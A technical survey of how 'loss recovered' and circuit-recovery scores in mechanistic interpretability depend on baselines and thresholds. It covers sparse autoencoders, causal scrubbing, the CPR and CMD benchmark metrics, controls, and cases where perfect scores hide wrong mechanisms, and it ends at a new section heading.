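A correct hypothesis should leave the loss unchanged. A more specific one allows more swaps, so it faces a harder test. The score is

$$\frac{L_\text{shuffled} - L_\text{scrubbed}}{L_\text{shuffled} - L_\text{model}}$$

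where $L_\text{shuffled}$ is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers among the model's outputs. Chan and colleagues chose this baseline because they want to explain why the model makes the guesses it makes. Someone with no idea could propose that the outputs have nothing to do with the inputs, and shuffling gives the loss under that proposal. They point out that it is higher than the loss of a calibrated guess, meaning one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. They also warn that the percentage can exceed 100% or be negative and is "not very meaningful as a fraction". They treat it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses.

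### A score of 72% that is worse than guessing

Their main example shows why the warning is needed. A small three-layer transformer classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". The first part of the hypothesis is that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equally many of each kind, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The second and third parts describe how these heads get their information. Parts one and two recover 88% of the loss, parts one and three recover 84%, and all three recover 72%.

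The intact model has a loss of 0.0003 on these strings. With shuffled answers the loss is 4.30, and with the full hypothesis it is 1.22, so

$$\frac{4.30 - 1.22}{4.30 - 0.0003} = 72\%$$

Only 26% of the strings are balanced. A program that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

This is less than half the loss of the scrubbed model. On the shuffled scale, the constant guess scores 87%, so any hypothesis that scores below 87% does worse than a guess that doesn't depend on the brackets. The table shows the scores when the constant guess counts as 0% instead.

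| Hypothesis | Loss | Score, shuffled baseline | Score, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part one without the check for an opening bracket | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Part one with that check | 0.30 | 93% | 47% |
| All three parts | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The shuffled loss is so high because the model is very confident. Shuffling gives about 38% of the strings the wrong answer. For the overall average to be 4.30, the loss on these strings must average about 11, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 70,000 for the answer that now counts as correct. A constant guess never has a loss that large on any string.

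The researchers also use this confidence to defend the 72%. Scrubbing mixes activations from different inputs but keeps their usual variation, so the scrubbed model is about as confident as the original and incurs a high loss whenever it is wrong. They expect that rescaling its outputs to match its actual accuracy would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess.

An intermediate result supports this. A hypothesis about how the first two heads get their information had a loss of 0.56, hardly better than the constant guess. But the scrubbed model still classified 87% of the strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". If it had given each of its answers with 87% confidence, its loss would have been 0.39. So the scrubbed outputs can carry information about the brackets even when the loss is poor. For the full hypothesis, rescaling is only expected to help.

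The shuffled baseline makes sense on this view because the shuffled outputs are exactly as confident as the model's. A score of 72% then means that the outputs are still related to the right answers, not that the hypothesis accounts for 72% of what the model does.

Differences between scores are easier to interpret than the scores themselves. The full hypothesis combines two accounts that scored about 87% and 84% separately. Their shortfalls add up to 29 points, close to the full hypothesis's shortfall of 28, so the two sets of errors seem to be largely separate. Another account gave an early head an important role and scored 88%. A deliberately bad variant, which replaced that head's output with its output on a random string, still scored 84%, so only 4 of the 88 points depended on the claim about that head.

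Even a difference between two scores can mislead. When the researchers split one input of the third head into several parts and resampled each part separately, the score rose from 77% to 84%. They don't count this as progress, because mixing parts from different strings only diluted a signal that the hypothesis failed to explain.

The method gave more encouraging results on a two-layer language model that continues repeated text. The usual simple account of this behaviour recovered only 35% of the loss, and adding several more routes for the information raised that to 86%. But one author wrote a few months later that they were confused about how to interpret the numbers. Another, Buck Shlegeris, still considered the metric the most reasonable one by a large margin, but he saw its main contribution as negative results about interpretability. His group stopped working on interpretability partly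 because of those results.

### Splicing in an autoencoder

For autoencoders, the score compares the model's loss when it uses the original activations, the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and zeros in their place. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures these losses on 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens that were not used to train the autoencoder.

Suppose the losses are 2 with the original activations, 3 with the reconstruction and 13 with zeros. Then

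$$\frac{13 - 3}{13 - 2} = 91\%$$

This sounds like a minor loss of quality. But a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the next token a probability of 13.5% (the geometric mean), and a loss of 3 means 5%. If replacing the activations with their mean gives a loss of 7, and this is the baseline, the same reconstruction scores

$$\frac{7 - 3}{7 - 2} = 80\%$$

On the zero-ablation scale, an autoencoder that ignored its input and always put out the mean activation would score (13 − 7)/11, or 55%.

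Setting the residual stream to zero does so much harm because later layers get almost all their information from it, including the identity of the current token. Setting one MLP's output to zero removes only what that MLP adds to the stream.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) measured the difference in Gemma-7B, which had a normal loss of 2.543 in those tests. The last column below is for a hypothetical autoencoder that raises the loss by 0.02 wherever it is inserted.

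| What the zeros replace at layer 13 | Loss with zeros | Gap | Score if the autoencoder adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 30.359 | 27.816 | 99.9% |
| MLP output | 2.588 | 0.045 | 56% |
| Attention output | 2.557 | 0.014 | −43% |

The same increase in the model's loss gives an almost perfect score at one site and a negative score at another. A residual-stream autoencoder's higher score is therefore not evidence that it is better than an MLP autoencoder.

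The loss of 30.359 is also far worse than ignorance. Gemma's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so giving all of them equal probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer produces exactly this loss, because no information reaches the output. After layer 13, the remaining layers turn the zeros into confident wrong predictions. An autoencoder that reduced Gemma-7B to a uniform guess at that layer would score

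$$\frac{30.36 - 12.45}{30.36 - 2.54} = 64\%$$

As with the shuffled brackets, confident errors push the baseline so low that a useless predictor gets a respectable score.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation easier to justify. An autoencoder with fewer and fewer active features eventually outputs a constant, and with a mean baseline its score then approaches zero, as it should. They also suggest reporting the raw increase in loss, which allows comparisons between sites in the same model, and they did so in their next paper.

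One of their autoencoders scored above 100% on an attention output in Gemma-7B's last layer. They traced this to their text, which differed from the data Gemma was trained on. On that text, replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss, so an imperfect reconstruction could lower it too. *SAEBench* gives the range of the score as 0 to 1, but the formula can produce scores below 0 or above 1.

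### The argument over zero ablation

In April 2024, Leo Gao, who worked on autoencoders at OpenAI, asked why zero ablation should be the relevant baseline. He was commenting on a forum post announcing *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier version of the same paper. In his experiments, zero ablation made the loss drastically worse. He guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it is far less capable.

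Two of the paper's authors largely agreed with him. Neel Nanda called the baseline "pretty sketchy" and said he preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream. Arthur Conmy said they had used zeros mostly for continuity with earlier work at Anthropic. Zeros are also a little easier to explain, since using a mean requires saying which text it comes from. Conmy added the underlying losses to the paper so that readers could rescale the scores.

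Nanda also argued that the choice of baseline made no difference to their results. The paper compares Gated autoencoders, which separate detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength, with ordinary ones at the same site. Both have the same original loss and the same baseline, so, as with circuits for the same task, changing the baseline can't change which one scores higher. This argument is correct and applies to most papers that propose a new kind of autoencoder, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a score of 95% is good enough to rely on.

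For that purpose, Gao proposed asking how much less compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the model with the autoencoder spliced in.

### Turning extra loss into lost compute

The conversion relies on a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts a language model's loss from the compute spent on training it. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + k\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. Suppose that the model used compute $C_0$ and that splicing in the autoencoder raises its loss by $\Delta$. The equivalent compute $C'$ satisfies

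$$k\,C'^{-\alpha} = k\,C_0^{-\alpha} + \Delta$$

Since $k\,C_0^{-\alpha} = L(C_0) - E$, this gives

$$\frac{C'}{C_0} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta}{L(C_0) - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is usually small, so $1/\alpha$ is large and a small increase in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. The table continues the example with an original loss of 2 and a zero-ablated loss of 13. It uses two invented curves, one with $E = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$ and one with $E = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.15$.

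| Loss recovered | Extra loss | Equivalent compute, first curve | Equivalent compute, second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 1.00 | 0.03% | 1% |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.8% | 5% |
| 98.2% | 0.20 | 15% | 30% |
| 99% | 0.11 | 34% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 90% | 93% |

Scores between 91% and 99% range from a ruined model to one that performs as if it had been trained with half or two thirds less compute.

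The row for 98.2% matches a real autoencoder, which Gao and his colleagues trained on GPT-4's residual stream in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. It has 16 million features and recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, a figure they give in a footnote for completeness. In the main text they report that inserting this autoencoder into GPT-4 raises its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

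Conmy objected that the method requires smaller language models to fit the curve, so one can't compute the equivalent from the autoencoder and its model alone. Gao replied that these smaller models need little compute compared with the large model and that many model series already include them. Nanda worried that it is hard to get the scaling law precise enough. The invented curves support this concern, since both show that 99.9% is good but their results at 91% differ by a factor of about 30.

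Conmy also objected that compute equivalents vary between sites, since an attention autoencoder does little harm wherever it is inserted. He withdrew the objection after Gao answered that any measure of reconstruction has the same problem. One could also rescale the compute figure by dividing it by the effect of an ablation, but that would again require choosing a baseline.

The compute equivalent puts the average damage on a scale that people can judge, but it doesn't identify what is missing. A GPT-4 whose loss matches that of a model trained on 10% of the compute may not behave like that smaller model. It may have kept most of its knowledge and lost some particular ability, or have become slightly worse at everything.

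### What current papers report

Zero ablation is still the common choice. SAEBench uses it, and so do the papers that reuse its code or formula. *C²R* (2026), which trains autoencoders to use their features more consistently across samples, reports SAEBench's score and interprets values of 1 or more to mean that the loss is no higher than the original model's. *Aligned Training* (2026) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* both define recovered cross-entropy with zeroed activations. All three papers use the score to compare autoencoders.

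*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead reports the raw increase in loss, which it calls "splice cost", and each model's original loss. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a standard autoencoder raises the loss by 0.115 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A variant that separately handles the main direction of variation in the activations raises it by 0.065 nats, which is 44% less. If zero ablation added 10 nats, the normalized scores would be 98.8% and 99.4%, and the improvement would look negligible.

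Raw increases in loss are easy to convert into other scales, but they aren't enough to compare different models. In the same paper, the standard autoencoders for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B both raise the loss by about 0.08 nats, from 3.96 and 2.88 respectively. An increase of 0.08 is usually harder to make up by further training when the loss is already low.

Several quantities with similar names have different denominators:

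| Score | What counts as 0% |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered in causal scrubbing | the model's outputs with shuffled answers |
| Loss recovered for autoencoders, usual version | activations set to zero |
| Loss recovered for autoencoders, mean version | activations set to their mean |
| Explained variance | a reconstruction that is always the mean activation |

Explained variance compares the squared error of the reconstruction with the squared error of always predicting the mean, and does not use the language model's loss. *Aligned Training* reports it alongside recovered cross-entropy, which has a zero baseline instead of a mean baseline. A score of 90% on one measure therefore does not imply 90% on the other. The autoencoder that always outputs the mean activation has an explained variance of 0, but it recovers 55% of the loss in the example with a zero-ablated loss of 13.

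### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find the features a model uses, but accurate reconstruction is only indirect evidence that they have succeeded. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature at a time. In principle, it could store a separate feature for every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without finding any structure. Because its reconstructions would be perfect, it would recover 100% of the loss with any baseline.

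Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a milder version of this problem in synthetic data whose true features they knew. They generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 features and the right level of sparsity. They then checked how closely each true direction matched the nearest learned one.

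When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each vector, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

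This experiment shows that autoencoders with the same explained variance can differ several-fold in how many features they find. It doesn't measure loss recovered, because the artificial data doesn't come from a language model. The explained variance was also only 70%, so a near-perfect reconstruction might still require the right features.

For real activations, from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, nobody has a list of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with crippled ones, in which some of the parts that normally learn stayed at or near random values. The crippled versions reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for full training. They also came close on three other tests:

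| Test | Crippled | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They fairly conclude that standard scores can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, but the crippled autoencoders are less random than the name suggests. In the strongest version, each feature direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. Part of the autoencoder's good performance may come from what it learned within those limits.

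SAEBench compared ordinary autoencoders on eight metrics. At the largest size and usual sparsity levels, the Matryoshka type did best on five of them, although it reconstructed activations slightly worse than its competitors. Someone choosing an autoencoder by loss recovered alone would have passed it over. Several types designed mainly to improve reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the benchmark's other tests.

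Loss recovered is especially insensitive to rare features, because loss is an average over tokens. If a feature matters on one token in 10,000 and leaving it out raises the loss there by 5 nats, the average loss rises by 0.0005 nats. With a gap of 11 nats, the score drops by less than 0.005 percentage points. The score is therefore almost no help in judging whether an autoencoder is suitable for finding rare but dangerous behaviour.

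Good features may still be hard to explain, and loss can help measure that. Gao and colleagues described each feature of some GPT-2 small autoencoders by the short text patterns that activate it. They then ran the model with activations predicted from these descriptions in place of the real ones. In the best case, the model did better than a predictor that sees only the previous token, but the descriptions accounted for only a small part of what the autoencoder reconstructed.

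Two autoencoder errors of the same length can raise the loss by very different amounts, because later layers are sensitive to some directions in the activations and barely affected by others. Gao and his colleagues found that, at equal squared error and equal sparsity, TopK autoencoders raised GPT-2 small's loss less than three other designs did. They saw the same pattern in GPT-4, though they had less confidence in those runs. This comparison doesn't show whether the other designs' errors were also worse than random errors. One could test that by adding random noise of the same length to the original activations and measuring the loss again.

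## Using the score to accept a circuit or compare methods

Most methods for finding circuits rank a model's connections by importance, and the researcher then decides how many to keep, usually based on the recovery score. A common rule is to accept the smallest circuit whose score reaches a threshold, often 85%. Another is to look for a score close to 100%. For example, Bertolazzi and colleagues stopped their search when the score was between 99% and 101%.

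A threshold has no upper limit, so it accepts a circuit that scores 140%, which a narrow band around 100% would reject. How strict a threshold is depends on the baseline. If the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, a score of 85% requires a logit difference of about 3.0 with a baseline of 0, but only 2.45 with a baseline of −3.5. In the second case, the threshold accepts a circuit that has lost 30% of the full model's logit difference.

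### The threshold can decide which model has the smaller circuit

Researchers also use thresholds to compare models. If one model needs fewer connections than another to reach the same score, its mechanism looks simpler. Elimadi (2026) found in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* that the choice of threshold can change which model's mechanism looks simpler.

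Elimadi further trained one copy of GPT-2 small on ordinary text (the standard model) and another on both ordinary text and text whose embeddings had been shifted slightly to raise the loss (the robust model). The second method is called adversarial training. Both models chose the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts. Elimadi then ranked the 32,491 connections in each model and scored circuits of increasing size on 200 prompts, using swapped names for the corrupted runs.

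| Connections kept | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32% | 20% |
| 512 | 73% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 89% | 97% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 92% |
| 8,000 | 91% | 98% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 99% |

At a threshold of 70%, the standard model has the smaller circuit, with 512 connections against the robust model's 1,000. At 85%, both need 1,000. At 90%, the robust model needs 1,000 and the standard model 4,000, and at 95% they need 2,000 and 16,000. The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's robustness check, and in a pair trained on a different text dataset. Elimadi doesn't count anything below 85% as a circuit. With that cutoff, the robust model never needs more connections than the standard one, but the cutoff is also a convention.

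Some of these sizes depend on small differences in score. The standard model's curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 connections, so lowering the threshold from 90% to about 87% would shrink its circuit from 4,000 connections to 1,000. The robust model's curve dips from 97% to 92% when the circuit grows from 2,000 to 4,000 connections. Elimadi reports the first size that reaches the threshold. If all larger circuits in the table also had to stay above 95%, the robust model would need 8,000 connections, and its advantage would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two.

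The baseline may matter here as well. Under Elimadi's formula an empty circuit scores 0, yet the circuits with 1, 2 and 4 connections score about −97%. Elimadi suspects that harmful connections rank high enough to be included. But the plain ratio would also give roughly −97% for an almost empty circuit with swapped names, so the IOI scores may have a baseline of zero. If so, moving the baseline to the corrupted run would raise the scores at 512 connections to 86% for the standard model and 80% for the robust one. The standard model would then need a smaller circuit than the robust model to reach 85%, the two would tie at 90%, and the robust model would need a smaller circuit only at 95%.

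Elimadi also measured the area under each curve, with circuit size on a logarithmic axis. The standard model has the larger area, 0.87 against 0.60, because it does better at most of the small sizes.

### CPR and CMD

Mueller and colleagues didn't want the choice of threshold to influence comparisons between methods, so their benchmark scores each method on circuits of many sizes:

1. The method gives every connection an importance.
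2. The most important connections form ten circuits, which contain at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections.
3. Each circuit runs with everything else set to its value on a fixed corrupted prompt. Its recovery score $R$ uses the logit difference, with the fully ablated model as the baseline.
4. Plotting $R$ against the proportion $k$ of connections kept gives a curve, and two areas summarize it.

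$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 R(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - R(k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve. Higher values are better, and it suits researchers who want to find the components that help with a task. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and 1. Its best value is 0, and it suits researchers who want to reproduce what the model does, including its mistakes. Mueller and colleagues build a different circuit for each score, keeping the connections with the highest importance for CPR and those with the largest absolute importance, whether helpful or harmful, for CMD.

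They approximate both areas by joining the ten points with straight lines, which amounts to averaging the ten scores with very uneven weights. The full model has a weight of 0.25, the 50% circuit 0.40 and the 20% circuit 0.20. The four smallest circuits, with 1% of the connections or less, share a weight of 0.014, so CMD is a poor measure of whether a method finds very small circuits. If a method's circuits scored 0% at every size up to 1% of the connections and 100% at every size from 2% up, its CMD would be 0.014, which looks almost perfect. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 320 connections, already more than some published circuits contain.

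The weights also explain the scores of useless methods. The last of the ten circuits is the whole model, which always scores 100%, so if all the others score 0, CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. Random circuits score close to these values in the benchmark, with a CPR between 0.25 and 0.32 and a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75.

In the following invented example, method A approaches the full model's score from below and method B overshoots it, which can happen when circuits leave out opposing components.

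| Connections kept | Weight | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or less (five circuits) | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.200 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.400 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0.250 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | | **0.95** | **1.42** |
| **CMD** | | **0.05** | **0.49** |

Method B is clearly better on CPR but clearly worse on CMD. At 20% of the connections, its circuit has twice the full model's effect, which adds 0.40 to CPR (0.20 × 2.0) and 0.20 to CMD (0.20 × 1.0). If both scores come from the same circuits, the overshoot in CPR (the area above 1) is (CPR + CMD − 1)/2, or about 0.45 for method B. The formula doesn't work for scores from the benchmark's default procedure, which uses different circuits for the two scores.

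### What the benchmark has found

In late 2025 the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight circuit-finding methods that three teams entered. For the IOI task in two models, the table compares each team's best entry with some of Mueller and colleagues' original results.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CPR, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
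|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Gradient estimate (EAP-IG-inputs) | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
| Entry: better edge selection | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Entry: hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Entry: path effects | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The edge-selection entry drops connections that help on some samples of the training data and hurt on others, then controls how many of the remaining ones are helpful. The ensemble averages the importance scores of four methods. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, since the best method seems to depend on the metric. It also depends on the model, as the path-effects entry, which scores whole routes from input to output, is among the best on GPT-2 small but close to random on Qwen.

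CMD leaves little room for improvement on the easier tasks. Hanna and colleagues' gradient method already scored 0.00 on arithmetic in Llama-3.1 8B, so differences of 0.01 between leading methods are hard to interpret. Harder tasks still separate the methods. On the difficult half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the best of the original methods scored 0.18 in the same model.

The highest CPR in the original results is 3.20, for the gradient method on IOI in Gemma-2 2B, which means that its circuits recover on average more than three times the gap. When connections are chosen by absolute importance instead, the same method has a CMD of 0.04. So its ranking can produce circuits that behave much like the model if connections that work against the right name are included, but leaving them out can produce a much larger logit difference in favor of that name.

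Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they could check directly whether methods rank the true connections above the others. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method scored 0.81. Patching each connection in turn scored only 0.28, although it had done very well on GPT-2 small. They suggest that patching scored low because it is so slow that they used fewer prompts for it, and because it tests connections one at a time, which can miss the effect of removing several together.

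Newer methods show the same split between the two scores. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) changed how the gradients are computed to account for components that compensate for one another, in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Their method's average CPR over 11 model-task combinations is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the earlier gradient method, but its CMD is comparable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear parts when computing gradients, on Llama-3.1 8B. RelP's average CMD is 0.08, slightly better than the 0.10 of EAP-IG-inputs and the same as that of a simpler gradient method from the original benchmark.

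*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares a new method, JuntaLearner, with a rival called MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr has the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshoot. JuntaLearner has the lower, and therefore better, CMD. Summed over the 12 combinations, 1 − CMD is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so their average CMDs are about 0.24 and 0.92. MAttr's average is worse than that of random circuits in the original benchmark, although those circuits consisted of individual connections and these consist of whole components.

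### Does CMD punish correct answers?

Edin and colleagues object that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying opposing components. The circuits used for CMD contain the connections with the largest absolute importance, so a strong opposing connection is included early and lowers the recovery score.

Suppose four connections contribute 3.0, −2.5, 1.5 and 1.5 to the logit difference, for a total of 3.5, and the baseline is 0. One method estimates all four contributions correctly, while another underestimates the size of the negative one and ranks that connection last.

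| Connections kept | Correct ranking | Opposing connection last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% |
| 2 | 14% | 129% |
| 3 | 57% | 171% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Average distance from 100% | 36 points | 29 points |

The objection holds, because the method with the correct ranking gets the worse result. But the main cause is choosing connections by absolute importance, which CMD doesn't require. The benchmark also accepts circuits that researchers assemble themselves, so a method that identifies which connections oppose the answer can balance them against the helpful ones. The edge-selection team did this by reserving a fixed share of each circuit for helpful connections, and its CMD scores were among the best in the competition.

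### Controls

A score of 90% is easier to interpret if one knows what an irrelevant circuit would score. The simplest control is a random circuit of the same size. Mueller and colleagues give every connection a random importance and average the results of three such rankings. Their CMD values imply that on most tasks a random half of all connections recovers almost nothing, so nearly any sensible method will beat a random circuit with a few hundred connections. A circuit of the same size chosen by a simple existing method is a stricter control.

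A second control ablates the circuit itself and leaves the rest of the model intact. The score for what remains is

$$R_\text{rest} = \frac{m_\text{rest} - m_\text{baseline}}{m_\text{full} - m_\text{baseline}}$$

and it should be close to 0. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* calls this quantity completeness, although a lower value is better. It reports that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 8B come close to the ideal pair of values, 1 for the circuit and 0 for the rest, on subject-verb agreement.

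Ablating the circuit and scoring the rest of the model can reveal that the circuit is missing a backup component. If two components can each do the task alone and the circuit contains only one of them, the circuit and the rest of the model both score 100%. A score near 0 for the rest of the model doesn't show that every part of the circuit is needed, because ablating the right circuit along with 1,000 idle connections gives the same score.

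The third control is to repeat the comparison with a second baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* did this for one of its comparisons, replacing activations with zeros instead of means. With either baseline, the activations inside the MLPs gave the smallest circuits and RelP did better than the usual gradient method.

### When the search is trained on the score

These controls matter most when a search has optimized the score directly. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections from GPT-2 small. The agent starts with the 3,000 connections that a gradient method ranks highest. Training rewards it for making the circuit smaller and penalizes it heavily if the recovery score, based on KL divergence, falls below a target.

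Khadka warns that a high score could be an artefact of this reward, since the agent might find a set of connections that satisfies the formula without being the model's mechanism. The score is also easy to reach. The 3,000 starting connections already recover most of the behaviour, so any large enough part of them meets the target. Khadka therefore applied three checks to circuits for seven tasks that the agent hadn't trained on:

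- **Ablating the circuit.** The rest of the model scored between −0.05 and 0.04, so the behaviour disappeared.
- **A random circuit of the same size.** It scored 0.00 on all seven tasks.
- **Known components.** Six of the tasks had circuits that people had analysed earlier. The agent's circuits contained all the named components on four of them, 11 of 12 on subject-verb agreement, and 7 of 8 on completing acronyms.

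The first check is strong evidence that the circuits include something the model needs. The third is weaker than it looks because the circuits are large. For predicting a gendered pronoun, the agent kept 628 connections and recovered all 7 known components. Khadka divides the model into only 158 nodes, and 628 connections have 1,256 ends. If a component counts as recovered when the circuit includes any of its connections, a random circuit of that size would probably recover nearly all of them too. A fairer test would count the connections between known components, or report how many other components the circuit includes.

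Khadka also compared the agent's circuits with the same number of connections taken from the top of the gradient ranking, which is a more informative test than the random control. The agent's circuits scored at least as high on nine of ten tasks, so its choices add something to the ranking it started from.

Khadka also compared the sizes of circuits that score at least 0.9. On IOI, ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that tests connections one at a time, found a circuit with 211 connections and a score of 0.90. The agent's circuit has 1,123 connections and a score of 0.96. The last few points can require many more connections. In Elimadi's standard model, going from 90% to 98% took four times as many. Part of the difference in size may therefore come from the agent stopping too early, and pruning its circuit down to 0.90 would show how much.

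## How a high score can go with a wrong mechanism

The only property of a circuit that affects its recovery score is its average output measure under the chosen ablation, so any two circuits with the same average get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Researchers who describe a mechanism also make claims about what each component computes and how the components pass information on, but the formula doesn't use those claims. If Wang and colleagues had misdescribed the role of every head in the IOI circuit, the circuit would still have scored 87%.

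How much this matters depends on how many explanations fit the network's behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted them in networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave the right answer on all the test data.

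They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, with one range of activations standing for 0 and another for 1. A network can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", or in many longer ways. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, about 45,500 in total.

They also started from an algorithm and searched for neurons that might carry out its steps. An assignment of steps to neurons passed only if copying a neuron's activation from another input changed the output exactly as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm would. They tried just two algorithms, and 159 assignments passed, including some for each.

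The counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding an idle connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 are presumably the same mechanism with different idle connections. The task also has only four inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little data to tell the readings apart. But larger networks had more readings. The median rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring sparse circuits didn't single out an explanation either. Training a network on several logic gates at once did lower the count, at least up to four gates, perhaps because it left less of the network unused.

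Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from such toy networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Two paths, either of which is enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The 2025 paper includes a network with only two components that shows exactly how a wrong circuit gets a perfect score.

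The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Components $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is $Y = A \text{ or } B$, so $Y$ always equals $X$. Ablating a component sets it to 0. As the output measure, take the average output when $X$ is 1 minus the average output when $X$ is 0. This is 1 for the full network and 0 with both components ablated. With only $B$ ablated, $A$ still copies the input and the measure stays at 1, so

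$$R = \frac{1 - 0}{1 - 0} = 100\%$$

The same is true of $B$ alone. Requiring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse because it excludes the correct circuit, which contains both components. It also leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Swapping them leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

Intervening on one component at a time distinguishes the candidates. Suppose $X$ is 0 and we set a single component to 1. If that component is outside the circuit, it stays ablated, so setting it doesn't change the circuit's output.

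| | Recovery score | Output if $A$ is set to 1 | Output if $B$ is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with $A$ alone | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with $B$ alone | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components matches the network in both columns. The experiment is ordinary activation patching, because each component has the value 1 on the other input. Ablating the circuit and scoring the rest of the network would also expose the error.

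The interventions to try are obvious in this example. They are less obvious in a language model, where a second path may be active only on some prompts or only after the first one fails, as with GPT-2 small's backup name movers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions for such cases as an open problem.

### A patch that creates the path it seems to find

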